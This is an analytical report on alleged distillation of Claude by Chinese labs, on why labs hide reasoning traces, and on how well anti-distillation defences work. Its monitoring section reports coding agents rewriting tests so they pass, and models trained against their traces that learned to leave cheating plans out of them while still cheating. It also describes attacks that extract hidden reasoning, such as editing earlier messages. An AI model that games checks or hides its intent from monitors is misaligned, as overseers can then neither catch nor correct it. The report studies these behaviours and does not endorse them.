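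Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Restricting access therefore seems to have worked better than anything else Anthropic has tried, although it could have missed an attempt. Such restrictions are of little use for a model that a lab wants to sell to everyone. In the June letter, Anthropic nevertheless told the senators that distillation was helping China approach Mythos Preview's capabilities. The link can only be indirect, since the campaigns collected outputs from weaker models. Opus's outputs contain no examples of skills that only Mythos has, but they might help Alibaba build a Mythos-like model sooner by improving its training data.

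### Resellers and logged conversations

Chinese labs generally reach Claude through resellers, also called "transfer stations". A reseller opens or takes over large numbers of accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment details, and sells access to people Anthropic excludes. One network held more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Because resellers serve many unrelated customers, a lab's requests are harder to notice.

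Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which complicates the counts because Anthropic cannot simply assign everything sent through an account to one company. Anthropic says it attributes campaigns with high confidence using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's traffic in February to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

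Many resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude without telling them, and sell the records to labs. SenseTime used such records, which it had bought from data vendors. A lab that gets its data this way never has to access Claude, so Anthropic has no account to close and no contract with the lab to enforce. Anthropic's counts exclude conversations that it cannot connect to an eventual buyer, and it gives no count for SenseTime.

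Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. That is plausible, but reselling popular models can be profitable in itself, and Anthropic reports no training run that used the data.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also acted as intermediaries. They secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as coming from Kimi or a DeepSeek model, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi also sent its users' conversations to Claude, but apparently only to make training data. Some of the material was sensitive. One person whose requests Moonshot forwarded was analysing camera footage of a particular individual and, in Anthropic's assessment,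 was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. DeepSeek forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database.

These cases matter for the argument about foreign armies because a military user who receives Claude's own answers doesn't have to wait for anyone to distil it. Claude's trained refusals and classifiers still apply to that user's requests, but Anthropic's customer identity checks have failed.

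Measures against resellers have a safety purpose that does not depend on distillation. Elsewhere in the September report, Anthropic describes a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A Chinese app studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 artificial personas on dating apps that claimed to be fully human. Neither user was training a competing model. A lab would want to close down resellers whether it cared only about competitors or only about misuse.

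### The replies

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter, and it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the American agencies' similar accusations in September, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Their silence is not an admission, since they may have other reasons for it. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that Alibaba was already disputing the American government's decision to list it as a Chinese military company, and its lawyers may well have advised it to say nothing more.

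China's Ministry of Commerce has answered more firmly on the companies' behalf. After American officials accused Moonshot in July, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Distillation may be common, but that would be a defence only for a company that had distilled. Neither statement addresses the false accounts or the forwarded conversations.

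Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. He argued that distillation is a standard technique that an established company is now trying to deny to others. SenseTime was not yet among the companies Anthropic had named.

The most useful Chinese criticism, Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), is harsh about both sides. Its title calls the founders of China's AI labs politically foolish, and the article objects that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different kinds of conduct. Training a competitor on Claude's outputs breaks a contract with Anthropic. Opening accounts with false identities is fraud. Forwarding users' conversations abroad without telling them wrongs those users, whether or not anyone trains on the answers. Huxiu suspects that Anthropic combines the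 three so that Congress will outlaw the training itself. Whatever Anthropic intends, the distinction is sound, and a government could punish the fraud and protect the users without banning distillation.

The forwarded conversations may have hurt the Chinese companies most in China. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in its headline. If true, Anthropic's claim is serious, even though it also helps Anthropic commercially by giving businesses that fear for their secrets a reason to avoid Kimi and DeepSeek.

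### The commercial reading

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic used distillation in its February post to argue for strict controls on exports of AI chips to China. Such controls would slow its Chinese competitors whether or not they distilled anything. Anthropic claimed that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and so did not show that the controls had failed. It added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

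The argument is also weaker than Anthropic suggests. In the same post, Anthropic says that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost, and in September it says that distillation also takes a fraction of the usual computing power. The more computing power distillation saves, the less a chip shortage can prevent it. Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of export rules, also told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that under existing rules, sending questions to a model through an API does not count as exporting it.

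Anthropic had long supported export controls before it made these accusations, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted, and it had given security reasons for them. Its position is therefore less likely to be a pretext, though it may also have inclined Anthropic to attribute any achievement by Chinese labs to distillation.

The planned share sale gives a second reason for suspicion, because investors would value a company more highly if the government protected its lead. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a public offering, and it wrote to the senators nine days later. In the letter, it complained that distillation turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses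 Alibaba*. It asked Congress to penalise the labs responsible, close gaps in the chip controls and make it easier for American labs to share information about threats. By November, Anthropic was preparing to sell up to $64.35 billion of shares, NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports.

However, the Senate Banking Committee was about to hold a hearing on AI, which explains the date of the letter at least as well as the share sale does. The accusations could also have made the shares less attractive, so a company that wanted only a high share price would have had some reason to keep quiet about rivals copying its product. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that the accusations might make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits, and he expected the doubts to have more effect.

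The campaigns had not visibly hurt Anthropic's sales by the summer either. Its revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second, when Alibaba was sending Claude millions of requests, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The campaigns may still hurt sales later, since a distilled model takes months to build and sell.

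Anthropic's prospectus offers better evidence of a safety motive. In it, the company told investors that it had limited the release of Mythos because of the model's cyber capabilities, and that this might have cost it revenue in the near term. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so the explanation is more credible there than in a blog post. The statement shows that Anthropic worries about misuse of Mythos, but not that it has the same reason for guarding Claude's ordinary coding skills, which most of the campaigns targeted.

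All of this assumes that the campaigns took place roughly as Anthropic describes them. Anthropic has not published the logs, and no independent investigator has reported checking them. The agencies' advisory offers some support. The agencies accuse StepFun, which Anthropic does not name, of distilling Claude, and they leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses. These differences suggest that the agencies did not simply copy Anthropic's findings, but they also mean that some accusations come from only one accuser.

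Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed off Claude's answers as their own would be especially easy to audit. If it is true, some of the two companies' customers should still have those answers in their files, and an auditor could compare them with Anthropic's copies, if Anthropic kept any.

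## Why labs hide their models' reasoning

Distillers want reasoning traces more than almost anything else a model produces. The Tribune quotes Anthropic calling them "the most valuable kind of data" for distillation. OpenAI has hidden its models' traces since September 2024, before it publicly accused any Chinese lab of distillation, and Google and Anthropic began hiding theirs in 2025. The labs' explanations have changed over time, and for a while they had little to do with preventing dangerous copies.

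### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning trace, while API developers saw neither the trace nor the summary. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it decided to hide the traces "after weighing multiple factors including user experience, competitive advantage", and the option of monitoring them. It did not mention the danger that someone could use the traces to train a copy without safeguards.

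OpenAI didn't say what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on reasoning it had paid to develop. That is the natural reading, but the traces would also have helped rivals who never trained on them, because they showed how o1 broke problems into parts and detected its own mistakes, and no other lab had released a comparable model. OpenAI did publish full traces for several problems in its announcement.

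It didn't explain the point about user experience either. Raw traces are long, repetitive and full of dead ends, so many people probably prefer a summary. That preference is a reason to show the summary first, with the full trace a click away.

### Monitoring and unfit text

OpenAI said the most about monitoring. A coding agent asked to repair a function that fails a test can cheat by altering the test so that anything passes. In a later study of such cases, OpenAI found that models often wrote the plan in their traces, in words as blunt as "Let's hack". In one set of tasks, a second model that read the traces caught about 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught about 60%.

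When OpenAI punished a model in training for traces that contained plans to cheat, the model learned to leave the plans out of its traces and went on cheating. A lab that wants honest traces should therefore not train them to look good. But without that training, a trace may contain insults, guesses about the user, or details of a dangerous method that the model leaves out of its answer.

OpenAI can monitor its models' reasoning traces whether or not customers see them, but hiding the traces removes an incentive to make them more pleasing to readers. If millions of people could read the traces, some would complain about what they found, and the easiest remedy would be to train the models to produce traces they liked. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, describes OpenAI's fear in much the same way.

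DeepSeek's R1 shows that labs can be tempted to train the reasoning they display. DeepSeek showed R1's traces to everyone, and in training it scored the whole response for harmlessness, including the reasoning. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. If OpenAI is right, this training made R1's traces more presentable but less reliable as a sign of what the model was doing.

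This is a real safety reason, but it has nothing to do with copying. It also doesn't justify hiding traces from everyone, because a lab could filter them or show them to developers who agree not to pass them on unfiltered. OpenAI did roughly this with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who runs the models can read their full traces. OpenAI said it had not trained the traces to look acceptable, and it advised developers to filter them before showing them to users. So OpenAI was willing to show traces that might contain unfit text when it had little commercial value to protect.

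Hiding traces from customers also doesn't guarantee that the traces remain an honest record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI wrote in the o1 announcement that it could not train "any policy compliance" onto the trace, but in the same post it described teaching o1 to reason about its safety rules there. It later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on traces that cited the rules and then, during reinforcement learning, hid the traces from the model that graded the answers. That protects the traces from some pressure but not all. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident. Hiding the traces from customers could not have prevented this, because the pressure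 came from Anthropic's own training.

### Rivals open up, then close again

R1's visible reasoning was popular. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI executives answered questions on Reddit. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised a more detailed view of the models' reasoning and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer, said that showing all the reasoning would lead to "competitive distillation" but that expert users wanted it, so OpenAI would look for a balance. On 6 February, OpenAI began showing a fuller account of the reasoning of o3-mini, its newest small model. This was still a processed version, in which a model had removed unsafe text and simplified difficult passages.

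This episode is some of the best evidence about OpenAI's motives at the time. The danger of o3-mini's traces did not change between 31 January and 6 February, but a competitor had made openness a selling point. Weil's worry about copying was also explicitly about competition. Still, OpenAI's change fits the monitoring reason, since the company continued to withhold the raw text.

Google, by contrast, at first showed the full traces of its reasoning models, and academic researchers used them. In January 2025, a Stanford-led group published s1, a model made by fine-tuning an open Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. With a simple method for making the model think longer, s1 beat o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Anyone at Google who read the paper would have seen how much an already strong model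 could learn from a small number of traces.

In May 2025, Google replaced the full reasoning traces of Gemini 2.5 with summaries. Developers objected on Google's forum that they could no longer see why a prompt had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, who ran AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, replied that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app and that summaries were a first step towards giving developers reasoning through the API. He acknowledged that some uses needed the raw text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. Nathan Lambert judges in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Google probably made the change because it feared distillation. Lambert is inferring this, but a cleaner interface for the app doesn't explain why Google also removed the traces from AI Studio.

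When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it made the model's thinking visible, saying this would help users trust the answers and help researchers study the model. It warned that people might use the traces to find ways around Claude's safeguards, and that a model might leave things out of its reasoning if it learned that the reasoning was shown. It did not list copying as a drawback. With Claude 4 in May, Anthropic began to summarise long traces, which it said were about 5% of the total. It said in its documentation that the summaries prevented "misuse", but did not specify what kind.

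Customers who needed the full text could contact Anthropic's sales team about a "Developer Mode". Talking to these customers would tell Anthropic who wanted the traces and why, but it wouldn't make offensive traces any more suitable to read. The arrangement therefore makes most sense if Anthropic was worried about copying or other deliberate misuse. It doesn't show whether Anthropic feared losing sales or feared copied models that lacked safeguards, because a lab with either fear would want to know who the buyer was. Stated criteria for access would have helped to distinguish these two motives, especially if a competitor with strong safeguards could have qualified.

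Claude 4 also provides some evidence that danger did not decide whether Anthropic hid a model's full reasoning. Anthropic summarised the thinking of both Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, but it released only Opus 4 under stricter protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It considered Sonnet 4 safe enough for its ordinary protections.

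### Danger moves to the front

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were defending hidden reasoning mainly as a way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. OpenAI begins its November account of its defences by discussing copies that lack safeguards, and says its protections for reasoning are now closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also cites copies without safeguards to explain why it encrypts Claude's thinking. The companies' explanations no longer mention user experience or explicitly cite competitive advantage.

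OpenAI rated o1-preview a low cybersecurity risk at release. Two years later, it placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. A warning about unguarded copies that would have sounded exaggerated in 2024 was reasonable by 2026. The labs had also discovered large campaigns to extract the traces, which gave them a new reason to tighten their protections.

But OpenAI adopted the policy when it considered this danger low, so the danger cannot be why the policy began. The labs also hide traces regardless of danger, so a customer cannot read the trace whether the question is about a tax return or a virus. The labs can argue that harmless reasoning also teaches dangerous skills, but OpenAI's study of this had mixed results. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after further training, student models with exact traces outperformed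 the others only at the highest computing budget tested.

The new justification is probably sincere and also convenient. A company that asks the government for help against Chinese rivals will be more persuasive if it talks about cyberattacks than about its own advantage. The competitive argument has also survived in another form. The "competitive advantage" of 2024 was OpenAI's own, but Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that the public could reasonably care about distillation because AI matters for "national competitiveness".

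The labs also give reasons for hiding traces that apply even if nobody trains a student model on them. OpenAI notes that a stolen trace can reveal information the model left out of its answer. If someone asks how to make a toxin, the trace may contain the recipe even though the answer is a refusal, and anyone who reads the trace would then have the recipe. This is a strong reason to hide traces on dangerous subjects, but not on ordinary ones such as tax returns.

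Anthropic's other reason is privacy. The API gives developers Claude's thinking in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can now use it. Anthropic says this rule protects private information if someone shares or leaks a transcript, and makes it harder for distillers to move stored transcripts to new accounts after a ban. The privacy risk is real, but the encryption makes it harder to manage, because developers cannot read the blocks to remove private information before sharing a transcript.

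### What hiding costs customers

Customers pay for the hidden text. When o1-preview came out, OpenAI suggested that developers allow about 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that needed them. At $60 per million output tokens, that came to as much as $1.50 for text the customer never saw. The customer also had to trust OpenAI's count of the tokens. Willison called the policy a big step backwards because he wanted to know how the model had evaluated his prompts. Anthropic similarly charged for the full thinking when it displayed only a summary.

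A visible trace also helps people find faults. Someone who sees only a wrong answer has to guess whether the model misread the question, chose a bad method or made a slip. One programmer couldn't get o3-mini to do a task that seemed easy, however he changed the prompt. He then tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its reasoning, and soon worked out that o3-mini had not been leaving enough room to carry out the right algorithm.

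The loss is more serious with agents, which may act for hours without supervision. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, so a company that can't read it may not intervene until the agent has done something destructive. Traces can give useful warnings even though, as O'Shei admits, they are not always reliable. Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint in its trace only about a quarter of the time.

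OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) strengthens this complaint. It reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. If so, OpenAI has kept the best available monitoring method for itself, and a bank that runs an OpenAI agent has to rely on summaries, the agent's actions and OpenAI's own checks. OpenAI's original safety argument for hiding traces was that they are so useful for monitoring, but their usefulness is also the best argument for letting the bank read them.

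Stronger protections have also added work for developers. Many shorten a long conversation before sending it back to the model, or change the agent's tools halfway through. Distillers also edit earlier messages, to trick Claude into decrypting and printing its reasoning. Anthropic's API therefore rejects such edits on its newest models, and on several others for accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Developers can have the affected thinking blocks dropped instead, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens the customer pays for. The company offers substitutes for the common edits, including a tool that summarises older messages, and says that leaving earlier messages unchanged reduces costs and response times.

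KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some requests its filters block since 24 September. It charges only when the filter, by Anthropic's own measurements, wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 innocent requests. A company that sends a million innocent requests might still pay for several hundred blocked by mistake.

These drawbacks are only weak evidence of a safety motive, since hiding reasoning can still be profitable if it slows rivals enough. Customers also bear some of the drawbacks, and it is harder for them to leave because the other leading American labs hide their models' reasoning too.

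### Outside researchers

Within days of releasing o1-preview, OpenAI emailed users who had tried to get at its hidden reasoning and threatened to withdraw their access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI models, and he complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing. OpenAI accused users in the email of trying to get around safeguards, although it had just named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the reasoning.

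Researchers can still study the reasoning traces of open-weight models, including R1 and gpt-oss, and many do. But they can't assume that the most capable models, whose behaviour matters most for safety, reason in the same way.

The labs have responded by giving selected organisations special access. Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive their developers, did not get the full traces when it examined o1 in 2024. A year later, OpenAI let it study o3's raw reasoning in a joint project on deceptive behaviour. OpenAI also gave METR, an American group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, access to GPT-5's traces before its release. METR reported that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published about the evaluation.

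Neither group sells a competing model, so OpenAI gave up little by helping them, and one can infer little from their access about whether OpenAI hides traces for safety or for profit. The approval requirement makes the arrangement a weaker substitute for open study. A university laboratory that wants to check METR's reading of the traces would have to ask OpenAI for the same access, and OpenAI could refuse.

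## How well the technical defences work

Hiding a model's reasoning is worth the disadvantage to customers only if distillers can't obtain the reasoning anyway. The labs also look for distillers and ban them, and researchers have proposed altering a model's outputs so that another model trained on them learns less. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting large improvements, but almost all the figures came from the companies' own measurements.

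### Finding coordinated accounts

A single distillation request can look like any customer's, so labs search for patterns across accounts. KultureGeek mentions repeated requests, similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) reports that Anthropic built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to detect such patterns.

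A campaign that OpenAI described in September shows why a lab has to look at accounts together. OpenAI saw 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July 2026 that followed a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The requests came from more than 4,000 users, so the average user sent no more than four in two days, too few for any limit on individual use to catch. OpenAI traced the prompt pattern to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

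The campaign had begun at low volume on 1 July, so the operators had nearly four weeks, though they may have gained little in that time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

A lab can ban a group of accounts without knowing who runs them, but it needs other evidence to name the company responsible. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans, according to AI News' *anthropic claude faces industrial scale ai model distillation*. Such evidence matters for a public accusation but does little to stop the next campaign.

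Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose significantly over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These counts are poor evidence of success, because the rise could mean that OpenAI got better at detecting distillers, that more distillers arrived, or that the same ones opened new accounts as fast as OpenAI closed them. Anthropic said in February that when it bans one account, another takes its place.

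Bans work better when new accounts are hard to open. OpenAI says it tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign, and it shares signs of attack with other model providers so that a distiller can't use the same network on another service. The protections also have to cover everywhere a lab's models are sold. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still had to bring the protections on models hosted by its partners up to the standard of its own products. In 2023, ByteDance lost its OpenAI account but kept its access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

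### Conversations bought from resellers

The signs of coordination disappear when a lab buys conversations that other people have already had. Suppose a reseller has 5,000 customers who use Claude to repair code, draft contracts and do homework. They write their own prompts and use Claude when they choose. Their use is real, so Anthropic sees thousands of people using Claude for ordinary purposes. The reseller saves every conversation and sells the records to a lab, which later uses them for training outside Anthropic's systems.

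Anthropic can still detect the reseller, for example by noticing that many accounts share a payment method. But it cannot see who will buy the records, and closing the accounts does not recover records the reseller has already sold.

Such records may be better training data than a distiller could collect for itself. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that good prompts are costly to produce at scale, so a distiller can't easily get new ones on demand. A reseller's customers supply them for free, and their prompts come from tasks they needed done.

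The resold records normally contain only what the customer received. If Claude returned an answer and a summary of its reasoning, the buyer doesn't get the full reasoning trace. Hiding the reasoning therefore limits what a student model can learn from resold conversations, even when the lab never finds the reseller.

### Anthropic's October figures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times reported the claim more precisely as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the reasoning tokens distillers were extracting.

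The percentage therefore covers only reasoning traces. Distillers could still collect Claude's ordinary answers. They could also have Claude grade a student model's attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly did.

Anthropic restricts which accounts and models can use a stored trace, runs a two-stage classifier to look for attempts to extract reasoning, and bans or limits persistent offenders. In September it also began charging for some blocked requests. This helps discourage extraction because a distiller who has to try thousands of prompts now pays for many of the failures.

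KultureGeek notes that no outsider has audited the result. Anthropic measured extraction on its own platform, so a distiller who switched to another lab's model, as Zhipu had already done, would count as a success for the defences. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to recognise, so the measured total could fall by 99% while distillers went on collecting traces by a method that escaped its classifiers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

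Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks get through. Anthropic addresses that with a comparison, saying the system is "roughly as robust" as its protections against helping people build bioweapons.

Even a classifier with a low error rate can block more customers than distillers if attacks are rare. If 1,000 of 10 million requests were attempts to extract reasoning, a classifier with an error rate of 0.1% would block about 10,000 innocent requests and at most 1,000 attacks. Attacks may be much more common, since Alibaba's campaign alone reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day by Anthropic's count. Working out how often Anthropic blocks the wrong people would require knowing what proportion of requests are actually attacks.

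Anthropic says in The Tribune that it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. The amount blocked is not evidence of how much still gets through.

### OpenAI's November test

OpenAI published its figures on 20 November, three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. The company measured how often simulated attackers succeeded, while Anthropic estimated how much real distillers were taking.

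| What the attacker tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI trained the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and placed classifiers on both the requests and the outputs, including what the model passes to other software. In a test of these defences, six models played the attacker and adapted their attempts to the system's responses, according to OKdiario. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that this was a black-box test, meaning the attackers could not look inside the target model. These conditions are realistic, and an attacker who adapts is a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts.

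A distiller would choose the route that works best, which against the new model is the current request. The success rate for that route fell about 25-fold, compared with the widely reported 270-fold fall for earlier prompts, from 54.0% to 0.2%. One attacker may also have done much better than the averages suggest. If five of the six attackers had always failed and the sixth had made a sixth of the attempts, an average of 0.9% would mean that the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time.

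The July campaign's 16,000 requests would yield about 3,700 traces at the old success rate for current requests, and about 144 at the new rate. These figures are only illustrative, because the campaign's requests went to earlier models and OpenAI has not said how many worked. A distiller could also send more requests, although each failure gives OpenAI another chance to find the accounts.

In July 2026, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks failed after the companies acknowledged the findings. The researchers' work is the nearest thing to an independent check of the defences, and it suggests that the labs closed particular gaps. However, it came before the defences that Anthropic and OpenAI described in the autumn, and both companies' later figures come from their own measurements.

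### How much data is enough?

The value of a 90% reduction depends on how much the distiller needs. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Alibaba between May and July. A defence that removed 90% of them would have left about 15 million, close to the total of more than 16 million that Anthropic reported in February for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together and publicised as an industrial-scale attack. A 99% reduction would have left about 1.5 million.

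The calculation is hypothetical because Anthropic's percentage applies to reasoning tokens, while the 151 million are exchanges. A distiller could lose nearly all the reasoning and still have the answer from every exchange.

Distillers have sometimes needed very little data. A Stanford-led group trained s1 on 1,000 Gemini traces, chosen from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and found that training on the whole pool added little. The traces probably did more to help an already strong model use its existing abilities than to teach it new ones. DeepSeek used far more data, roughly 800,000 examples, to distil R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

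Another way to judge a defence is by how long it delays a distiller. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. Suppose a distiller working at that rate wanted 800,000 examples and got one usable example from every exchange. Without defences it would need half a day. After a 90% cut it would need five days, and after a 99% cut about seven weeks. If it instead wanted 800,000 records of long programming tasks, with 30 exchanges in each, it would need about five months after a 90% cut and about four years after a 99% cut.

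The difference between 90% and 99%, which Anthropic leaves open, could matter more than the difference between no defence and 90%. A five-day delay helps neither safety nor business. A delay of several months might give software companies time to fix flaws before a copied model could find them, and would also give the lab several more months of sales.

These estimates assume that a distiller keeps collecting the same kind of data, only more slowly. A distiller could instead use answers and summaries, or select its examples more carefully, as the s1 group did. OpenAI had mixed results with exact traces, so a 99% cut in them would not mean that a student model learned 99% less.

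### Making outputs harder to learn from

Some defences give the distiller data that looks useful but trains a worse student model. In their September advisory, the American agencies recommended altering responses. It is difficult to harm the student without giving customers worse answers.

Savani and colleagues proposed a method called antidistillation sampling in 2025. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token from a probability distribution, and the method changes that distribution. Let $c$ be the prompt and the answer so far, and let $v$ be a possible next token. The teacher then chooses $v$ with probability

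$$q(v \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v \mid c)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v \mid c)\right).$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability the teacher would normally assign to the token $v$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term $\Delta$ estimates how much training on $v$ would harm a student, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the lab gives that harm. When $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

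The lab doesn't have the distiller's student, so it estimates the harm with a small model of its own, called a proxy. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's parameters and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on a set of test problems, which is higher when it does worse. The gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\phi)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the lab computes

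$$\Delta(v \mid c) = \frac{\log p_{\phi + \varepsilon g}(v \mid c) - \log p_{\phi - \varepsilon g}(v \mid c)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The first term comes from a proxy that the lab has made slightly worse at the problems, and the second from one that it has made slightly better. If the worse proxy gives a token a higher probability than the better one does, learning to output that token probably makes a student worse, so the teacher outputs it more often.

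In the train question from earlier, suppose the teacher has written "186 divided by" and gives an 80% chance to "155", the right number, and 20% to "2.35", which repeats the slip about minutes and hours. Let $\tau$ be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.1, and suppose that $\Delta$ is −5 for the right number and 5 for the wrong one. The formula raises the chance of the wrong number from 20% to about 40%. A student trained on many such answers would learn the slip, but a customer would also see it about twice as often. The method harms customers less when the harmful token is only an odd choice of words.

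Libon and colleagues report that in experiments on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. This is much better than making the teacher's choices more random, but few customers would pay for a model that had become 20% less accurate. A lab could alter only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, which would protect most customers but would again depend on detection. Customers whom the lab wrongly suspected would also be worse off than if they got an error message, because they might rely on a subtly worse answer without knowing that something had gone wrong.

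Rewriting a reasoning trace after the teacher has finished can partly avoid this drawback, because the final answer can stay the same. Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 that trace rewriting lowered student accuracy by up to 61.3%, though this was their best result rather than a typical one. Rewriting is less useful to a lab that already hides its traces, unless distillers extract them.

Anthropic has apparently altered the output of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's API could add fake tool definitions to a session and summarise the model's reasoning between tool calls. A student model trained on such a session might learn to call tools that do not exist.

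### DistillGuard's disappointing results

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang compared nine versions of simpler defences and tested each student model on 500 competition maths problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversations that another model graded out of 10.

| Defence | Versions tested | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the answer | Three strengths | Maths score of 69.4% at full strength, against 67.8% with no defence |
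| Replacing some answers with wrong ones | 5%, 15% and 30% of answers | Conversation score down from 8.20 to 7.63 at 30%; little change in maths or programming |
| Removing the working | One | Maths score down to 31.4%; no harm in programming |
| Cutting off long answers | After 512 or 1,024 tokens | No score down by more than 7% |

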